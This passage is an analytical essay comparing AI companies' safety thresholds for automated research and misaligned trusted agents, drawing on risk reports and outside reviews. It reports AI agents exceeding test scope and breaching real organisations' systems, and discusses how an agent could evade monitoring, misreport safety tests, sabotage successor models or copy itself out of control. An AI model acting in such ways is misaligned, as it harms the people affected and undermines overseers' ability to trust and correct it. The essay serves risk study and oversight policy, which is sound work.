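| Anthropic | Either models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation and seems likely to accelerate further |
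| Google, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates |
| Google, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

Some of these tests assess whether AI could replace researchers, and others measure how fast the field is moving. A developer can in principle assess replacement before progress accelerates. Speed is more directly related to the danger, but by the time a company has measured several months of fivefold progress, much of the warning time is gone. Anthropic partly avoids this problem because its threshold covers a doubling that the company observes or expects.

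OpenAI's High level is defined by the assistance a model gives researchers, so a model can reach it without measurably changing the pace of progress. Even with an excellent assistant, a researcher may still spend most of the week waiting for processors to become available.

Anthropic's cost limit can include agents that cost much more than the staff they replace. If its research staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), a set of agents that could do all their work for $5 billion would count. A company might well pay that much for researchers it can copy and run overnight. The requirement to replace the entire staff is much stricter. Agents that could do everything except choose which projects to fund would not meet it, even if they had taken over almost all the daily work. Anthropic would then have to rely on its measure of progress.

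### Why twice the research is less than twice the progress

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power to train their best models, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Together these increase "effective" scale 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' gains in one. Because yearly gains multiply, the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

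Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Automated research mostly improves algorithms. On Anthropic's numbers, if computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Researchers' output probably has to rise by more than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for processors. If the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of output, for example, quadrupling output only doubles the speed.

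| Change from a normal year | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Total gain | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Researchers' output doubles | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic progress doubles in speed | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress triples in speed | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

On these assumptions, doubling research output speeds up AI progress by only about a fifth, and reaching Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace would take nine times the output. The square-root relationship between output and algorithmic progress is a guess. But even if the two rose in exact proportion, Anthropic's researchers would need to triple their output to reach the threshold.

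The calculation leaves out any effect agents have on the supply of computing power. If agents also helped design better chips or build data centres faster, the first factor would grow and the threshold would be easier to reach.

### Twofold and fivefold

Reaching OpenAI's fivefold Critical threshold would take far more than two and a half times the research output needed for the twofold threshold. In Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one is a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. If computing power still only tripled that year, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast as usual. Under the square-root assumption, that would take 81 times the usual research output, compared with nine times for the twofold threshold.

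The two companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with the pace in 2024. If larger budgets alone had doubled the pace since then, its fivefold threshold would be only 2.5 times the pace people would now reach without AI, which is not far from Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's baseline changes over time, because it uses the pace the company would expect today without much help from AI, as well as the fastest sustained pace it has seen under those conditions.

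Anthropic's threshold is lower, but crossing it has less definite consequences. OpenAI's rule on halting development applies at its Critical threshold. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity, pursue ambitious security projects and publish risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. It recommends that every company at this level protect its models from the most capable governments and from its own insiders, including the chief executive. It also warns that AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, and might manipulate it.

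Anthropic's commitment to delay a model at this level applies only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have made a strong case that theirs are safe. The commitment doesn't cover a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation, although Anthropic could still choose to pause.

For the developer that needs 12 months to build safeguards, a threshold set at a twofold speedup in progress is already late, and one set at fivefold is much too late. OpenAI's framework partly compensates by requiring some protection earlier, at its High level. But it has no level between High and Critical, so progress could triple in speed without reaching a new threshold.

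### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten its research threshold four times since adding it in October 2024.

| Version | What counted | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development | Rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities need more than its ASL-3 safeguards |
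| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace compared with what Anthropic would expect without AI | To reflect the underlying intent better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but the pace must also be double the fastest seen without AI | To exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown |

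Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the levels from March 2025. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training run had added another 3-fold. Together these give about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. This is much higher than the newer example's 81-fold mostly because the newer example leaves out the third factor. Without that factor, the old figures give about 12-fold a year, or about 140-fold for two years of progress in one.

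The larger change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was the removal of the threshold for models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to argue explicitly that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The new policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which covers some of the same risks. In the introduction, Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which careful companies fall behind if they stop and others don't. That is a reason to make safeguards more conditional, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the easier of the two thresholds to measure, and the same document says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds".

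Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was the first version to contain both current tests. Anthropic described most of the revision as clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes to the threshold. One of these changes was helpful because a company can observe its present staff and their costs, while a comparison with the average pace of 2018–2024 depends on rough historical estimates.

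To illustrate the July change, suppose the fastest sustained pace without AI was 9-fold a year, and a chip shortage would now cut it to 3-fold. That is half the pace, because 3-fold progress takes two years to reach 9-fold. If agents make up the loss and progress stays at 9-fold a year, the main condition is met under the April wording, because the pace is double what it would have been without them. Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year.

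Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a steady pace might well stay steady. It also raised the standard for the trend, which previously only had to be one that "could lead" to greater acceleration and now must be one that "seems likely to". The reasoning fits the worry about warning time, since a developer has as long to prepare as before if its field is not speeding up. But in the example AI is responsible for half the progress, and if the chip shortage ended, the pace could jump before anyone had built the safeguards. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

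### GPT-6.2 Astra at High

OpenAI's rating for AI self-improvement changed within a few months. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, rated none of GPT-5.6's three models High in this category. In September the company said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

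OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) alongside two new models on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Astra is the first model meeting that threshold that OpenAI has released outside the company, though an internal model may have met it earlier.

OpenAI used capability evaluations to assess the High level and listed other assessments separately as informational. It also tracks its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models' general ability on a single scale. The next day OpenAI published its broader records of research acceleration, which also compare the cost of agents with the cost of human labour and show how researchers divide their time. This mix is sensible because the definition of High concerns a model's effect on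 researchers, and a test can only show what the model can do.

The rating may be reasonable even though agents in OpenAI's own usage records finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That success rate would be unacceptable for a mid-career engineer, but an agent can attempt many more tasks. If a researcher assigns ten three-hour tasks in a day and 46% succeed, the agents complete about 14 hours of work. Checking each attempt for half an hour takes five hours, so the researcher gains about nine hours, roughly what one good engineer would add. This estimate is crude, and it fails if the researcher can't tell good results from bad ones in half an hour.

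The High rating's practical effect is hard to isolate because both models had also reached Critical for cybersecurity, so they already needed OpenAI's strongest safeguards. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for acknowledging the High rating plainly, but doubts that its monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they were needed most.

OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, but now that such a model has been released, every other AI company can buy the same assistant. OpenAI's internal safeguards don't slow the research that its customers do with it.

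### Anthropic's verdict and its margin

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which is different from concluding that the risk was high. METR (2026) published a second version of the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but recommended reading the original.

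In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic again concluded that its models did not meet the threshold and rated the overall risk low. According to a news report carried by Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the pace had doubled. Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to the company's main software. Anthropic was also less confident in its conclusion than before, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page report, says the company held its verdict with "noticeably less conviction".

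If Anthropic's estimate is right, the company was further from the progress threshold than "not yet twice as fast" suggests. The threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double, but in Anthropic's example, doubling the speed of research would raise that pace to only 1.5 times normal if computing power grew as usual. The conclusion that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold therefore seems sound, even if the estimate is off by a fairly large amount.

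The other test, whether models could replace the whole research staff, relied more on the tasks that were saturating. METR tentatively judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 could not fully automate weeks-long research projects, which gives some support to Anthropic's assessment on this test.

As the tests become less informative, the assessment has to rely more on estimates of how fast the company would be moving without AI. Nobody can observe that speed directly, and it gets harder to imagine as staff forget how they used to work. Anthropic could estimate it by having some teams do comparable projects without agents, but those teams would fall behind, and a company competing with other developers has little reason to accept that.

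## Thresholds for trusted agents that may be misaligned

An agent doesn't have to replace a research team to do lasting damage to AI development. If a company has already let it into the system that trains the next model, tampering with one training run might be enough. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this danger, which it calls "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system reaches the threshold when all of these are true:

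- People rely on it heavily.
- It has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and for subterfuge.
- It could therefore plausibly commit sabotage that brings "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

The first two conditions, unlike the thresholds for cyberattack, depend on what people have done with the system. A model can cross this threshold without becoming more capable if its developer puts it to a new use, and the developer can bring it back under the threshold by taking away its access.

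### What the wording requires

Anthropic gives no figures for these conditions, so a developer has to judge whether they are met. A reasonable test of reliance is whether anyone would redo the system's work before acting on it. Sensitive assets at an AI company would include training data, model weights and the results of safety tests.

A system can meet all four conditions and still be well behaved, because Anthropic's wording covers what the system could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". The developer therefore has to suppose that the system has bad aims, whether a person supplied them or training went wrong, and work out how much damage it could do. The developer addresses whether its aims really are bad in the safety argument that follows.

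Anthropic also measures the harm as an increase in the probability of a catastrophe, instead of in deaths or dollars. Suppose an agent hides a dangerous flaw in its successor, and the chance of a global catastrophe over the next twenty years rises from 2% to 4%. On the day of the sabotage, nobody has died or lost any money. Even years later, nobody could observe the increase. Anthropic also doesn't specify how large an increase is "substantial".

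The word "irreversibly" narrows the threshold a good deal. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage, presumably because a company that finds corrupted training data can discard the model and train another. A model that has copied itself out of the company is an exception, because the company may notice the copy and still be unable to get it back.

### Why moderate autonomy is enough

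OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that can attack well-protected targets by itself, which takes great skill because the attacker starts outside. An agent that a company has already given access doesn't need to break in. It also doesn't need to carry out the whole plan itself. If it misreports one safety test, the company's staff may release an unsafe successor in good faith, and any catastrophe would come later, through the actions of others.

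The agent needs only enough autonomy to pursue an aim of its own during ordinary work. Subterfuge is probably the harder requirement. Sabotage that has to stay unnoticed for months in a company full of specialists leaves little room for error, and an agent can't easily recover from a mistake that exposes it, so "Moderate" may be too low a threshold for subterfuge. But setting the threshold too low does little harm, because the developer only has to write a safety argument somewhat earlier than necessary.

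### One model in two jobs

Suppose a developer gives the same model two jobs. It helps students with homework as a public chatbot without tools, and it works inside the company as an agent that prepares training data for the next model, starts training runs and summarises safety test results for managers. A capability test gives the same result for both jobs because the weights are identical.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic treats each kind of misalignment risk as the product of three terms: the chance that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The figures below are invented and use a simple probability in place of the expected harm.

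| | Public chatbot | Agent in the training system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that, if misaligned, it does something that could lead to a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| All three together | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The agent is 2,000 times as dangerous as the chatbot, even though its safeguards are one-fifth as likely to fail. The developer could reduce the danger in the second row in an afternoon, faster than it could retrain the model, by withdrawing the agent's permission to change training data and having staff read the test results themselves. Danger can also grow just as fast, for instance if an employee connects the chatbot to a company account.

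A public chatbot can be used in high-stakes settings, since a minister or an engineer at a rival AI company might rely on it. Anthropic argues in the Risk Report that outside use is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own internal use.

### Why AI companies come first

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use extensively themselves, and later perhaps to systems in government. If a hospital's agent tampers with records, the hospital can replace it with one that need not share the fault. But at an AI company, the faulty agent may have helped train its replacement, and may also have produced some of the evidence that convinced people the replacement was safe.

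Companies may also never release some of their most capable models. The Risk Report covers an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer that assessed misalignment only before a public release would never assess a model like Model 2.

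Other companies have the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed misalignment risks from agents the companies use internally.

According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

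### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with each developer making "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

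Anthropic's latest argument, in its August 2026 Risk Report, mainly covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of July 15. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its earlier reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026, when Anthropic called this danger "sabotage". In April, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview, but added that it was higher than for previous models and that the company would need to speed up its work on safeguards.

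In its August report, Anthropic calls a model's internal computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment.

Anthropic then separates known misalignment from misalignment it might have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, limited to situations narrow enough for training and tests to miss. The argument has eight claims, and the first five matter most.

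| Anthropic's claim | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Clean test results stop being good evidence, which undermines most of the other claims |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Faults the company has already seen could contribute to a catastrophe, and only mitigation stands in the way |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A model could be undermining much of its work, and Anthropic considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" |
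| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | A model that passes every test could do great damage in a situation nobody tested |
| 5. Mitigation is likely for harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | The low rating depends on the models rarely attempting anything catastrophic |

**Covert capability** is, roughly, a model's ability to defeat the oversight its developer depends on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without the first. Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and it then passes all its alignment tests. If the tests expose 95% of misaligned models and never fail a sound one, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If misaligned models hide their misalignment so well that the tests expose only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 4%, so passing is almost no evidence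 that the model is aligned.

Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly on tests of covert reasoning and action. These tests are sensible, but a model with strong covert abilities might hide them during testing, a limitation Anthropic lists first. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so.

Anthropic's evidence on known misalignment has changed since July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cyber tests, one more than the company had disclosed in July. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that believes its targets are simulated may have nothing wrong with its aims. Anthropic gave Congress much the same explanation in a letter that, according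 to Calvin, it later walked back.

That explanation fits another case less well, because the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on August 4, ten days before the Risk Report came out, but Anthropic didn't publish its own assessment until October 23.

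None of these incidents came close to catastrophe, so the claim that expected harm is low still seems right. But Anthropic also finds it reassuring that its models misbehave either in pursuit of their assigned goals or unsystematically. Mowshowitz worries that the company takes more comfort in this than it should, and the Hugging Face attack supports that worry, because those agents were also trying to pass a test.

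Anthropic has four lines of evidence against hidden pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained Mythos 5 and Model 2, and its alignment assessment. It considers each enough to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and all four together enough for "very unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but these are not, because most of them assume that Anthropic would have noticed misbehaviour, and that assumption depends on the first claim.

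Anthropic is less confident about the context-dependent kind. Mowshowitz objects that this kind could be just as dangerous, because the context might be that the model is sure nobody is testing it.

Anthropic's main argument about mitigation is that a model would have to try repeatedly to do serious damage, and that the company would catch at least one attempt. If it had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty, but only a 19% chance of catching at least one of two. The argument is therefore stronger for slow sabotage than for a single irreversible act, which Anthropic addresses with a separate argument. Mowshowitz found that separate argument unconvincing for a model that copies itself out of the company.

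Two disclosures further weaken the case for mitigation. The Risk Report itself describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which is close to the situation in the threshold. Anthropic also disclosed that it found the break-ins from its cyber tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records, and that its first search missed one of them. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, which is some reassurance about the past.

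**What the list leaves out.** The seventh claim is that Anthropic has thought of the right threats. It lists eight. They include poor or dishonest work on safety research, tampering that helps or corrupts later models, escape from the company's control, and interference with other AI developers or governments. Mowshowitz points out that the list concentrates on deliberate harm, while much of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was incidental. A training system can suffer as badly from an agent that is careless about side effects as from a hostile one. (The eighth claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, concerns people or AI systems that plant a fault on purpose.)

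If the claims about naturally arising misalignment are taken at face value, the risk is very low. Anthropic rated it "low" rather than "very low" because it had become less certain. The higher rating therefore reflects lower confidence in the argument more than any particular danger the company had found.

### What METR accepted

METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had rated it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

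Their criticisms explain why. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without strong evidence about the models' aims or the company's ability to catch misbehavior, the case for low risk rests mostly on the models' limited capability.

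This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. A model that can't carry out catastrophic sabotage is safe whatever its aims, but only while it lacks that ability. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 between mid-July and early December. Time horizons don't measure subterfuge, but it would be surprising if models had not improved at it at all. In June, METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities even on software tasks.

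Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's argument may be fairly simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk first becomes plausible. As the risk gets harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the models lack any tendency to deceive or sabotage. METR's doubts were about monitoring and alignment, so the weakest parts of Anthropic's argument are the ones it will soon need to rely on most. Restricting access is the most dependable of the remaining options because it works even if the company has misjudged the model, but it also prevents the agent from doing some of the work the company wanted it to do.

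Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR's conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was reviewing it. METR had much greater access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also judged the catastrophic risk from July's models to be low. The November review found it plausible, however, that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

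### Google's and OpenAI's alternatives

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had exploratory levels for instrumental reasoning, which is a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal. In April 2026, Google replaced these with a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model works in. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

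Once a model reaches the level, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, taking high-risk internal uses into account, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. Google therefore also considers access, but only after a model has shown the ability.

Google and Anthropic disagree more about how bad the outcome could be. Because this is only a tracked level, Google does not require a full safety case. It expects severe harm from misalignment only at the higher levels, where models greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Anthropic's wording implies that a much less capable system could raise the odds of a global catastrophe if people trusted it with enough. Anthropic's view seems more accurate for an agent that handles safety tests, because one false result could affect the release of a far more capable model.

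Google can also accept a model at the tracked level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This would be a good rule if developers could measure those tendencies reliably, but METR found Anthropic's evidence about them inadequate. Google would need better evidence to rely on the rule.

OpenAI bases its trigger on ability in a different field, cybersecurity. A model rated High in that field requires specific misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The three approaches would treat the model with two jobs quite differently.

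| | As a public chatbot | As an agent in the training system |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably below the threshold, unless people rely on it in high-stakes settings | At the threshold, if it is moderately capable of autonomy and subterfuge |
| Google | At the tracked level if it has the stealth and awareness, whatever its job | At the same level, but the assessment must consider this use if it is high-risk |
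| OpenAI | Specific misalignment safeguards not triggered by this use | Specific safeguards required if the model is High for cybersecurity and the deployment is large |

OpenAI's trigger makes sense for an agent that might break out of its restrictions, since that takes cyber skill. It fits the training agent less well. An agent that is poor at hacking could still misreport a safety test, because the company has already given it the results.

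## Where the threshold should sit

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would each treat the same training agent differently, but all three would build more autonomous agents and add safeguards when one crosses a threshold. Many people outside the companies reject that approach. Some would have stopped development before today's agents existed, and others think a threshold defined by the model leaves out most of what makes it dangerous.

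### How early to draw it

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, argues for an early threshold. It sorts AI systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second it chooses between branches of a program, at the third it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth it decides what to do next and when to stop. At all four levels, people have written every function the system can use. At the fifth, the model writes new code and runs it. The paper counts only this level as fully autonomous and says nobody should build such systems.

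Mitchell and colleagues base their argument more on control than on skill. Developers who write an agent's functions can leave out the dangerous ones, for instance by blocking contact with outside parties. Once a system writes its own functions, steps that look harmless separately can combine into something no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and judged that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. They also cite a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered that the alarm was false only by comparing different warning systems.

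The proposed ban is difficult to apply because ordinary coding agents already write and run code. It covers code "beyond predefined constraints", so it might allow an agent in a sealed test environment, but the threshold would then depend on whether the environment is sealed, not on who writes the code. The judgement about benefits also comes from sorting published claims about agents, not from measurements. The missile example supports requiring a person to check before an agent does something irreversible, which is a narrower rule and much harder to dispute.

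*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recommends avoiding agency itself where possible. It starts from the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. The paper argues that nobody yet knows how to give an agent goals without loopholes, and that these loopholes become more dangerous as agents become more capable. Its proposed alternative, Scientist AI, explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, as when a predicted election result influences voters. To prevent this, the system can answer as though it did not exist.

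Scientists could use such a system directly, but it could also check agents' proposed actions. Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch on a hospital's network. Scientist AI estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance that the patch will disable patient monitors. The hospital tolerates at most 1 in 10,000, so the agent can't install the patch yet. The hospital would then have a probability limit for each action, although AI companies have avoided setting one for severe harm as a whole.

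*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To let serious harm through, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training directly rewards that. The proof relies on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are at the start.

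It also doesn't stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. That might take little more than a loop that queries the predictor for the action that would best achieve a goal, then takes that action. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component alongside independent verification and operational controls. This seems the more realistic role for it now, because companies already sell agents and customers want systems that complete tasks as well as make predictions.

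Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that harm depends on how much power people grant it. They expect people to grant it slowly where mistakes are costly. They favour resilience over limits on models. Resilience means defences that contain damage whatever its cause, such as patched software and organisations that can recover. A limit on models fails once one developer ignores it, but patched software is still safer against any attacker, human or AI.

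The Hugging Face attack counts against this view, because nobody granted the agents power over that company's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the agents gained access through ordinary failures of isolation and monitoring, which good security practice is meant to prevent. That is fair, but resilience takes time to build. At METR's latest rate, agents' time horizons would grow about tenfold in the year a hospital might need to replace vulnerable equipment. Resilience also works only if people can recover from the harm. It is much better suited to a campaign of 200 frauds, where banks can learn from the first dozen, than to the release of a pathogen.

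How early the threshold should come may depend on whether people can reverse the harm. A late threshold and good defences may be enough for reversible harm, but when harm is irreversible, evidence of danger could arrive only once the disaster has happened.

### What a model can do, or what people let it do

The main reason to base a threshold on capability is that a developer can test it before anyone uses the model. An agent's access can change within hours, and anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads public ones can choose its permissions. A developer that publishes weights can't control how people use them, so it can limit only the model's capability.

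But ability alone explains little of the danger. A model could be thousands of times as dangerous preparing training data as helping with homework. The number of copies matters too, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably got further as a group than one of them could have alone. A company could go from a hundred copies to a hundred thousand without its model scoring any higher on a capability test. OpenAI's "large-scale internal deployment" is the closest thing to a threshold for the number of copies, but it doesn't include a figure.

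Two essays from November 30, 2026 show how differently company leaders see this. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on which safeguards developers build, how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the risks can be very small if developers make the right choices.

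OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman are less confident that care will be enough. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. On that view, restricting a system's permissions could not by itself justify crossing the next one.

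Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that careful operation will be enough for superintelligence. This doubt seems justified because limits on access work only if the system can't get round them. As long as testers can show that a model is poor at hacking and deception, its developer can reasonably base the threshold on the model's access and permissions. Once testers can't show that, the developer has to consider that the agent might change its own access, and the model's abilities become a better basis for the threshold.

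### Fixed lines or overall arguments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set its thresholds in advance and implied that the company would stop if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Since then, the company has relied more on Risk Reports, in which it argues case by case that the danger is acceptable.

Anthropic said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests were too easy to show that the models were dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments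 and rivals to act, but its uncertainty weakened its case.

Fixed thresholds can also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, discuss the company's worry that a developer has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if crossing it brings very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that instead makes an overall argument about risk can admit to more danger without stopping work.

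The objection to this change is that companies move their thresholds as models approach them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. When companies don't publish what they changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

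Anthropic publishes its reasons for changing its thresholds, but the timing can still look bad. In July 2026 it narrowed its threshold for automated research, which until then had centred on AI doubling the pace of progress. In November METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Readers have little way to check whether Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

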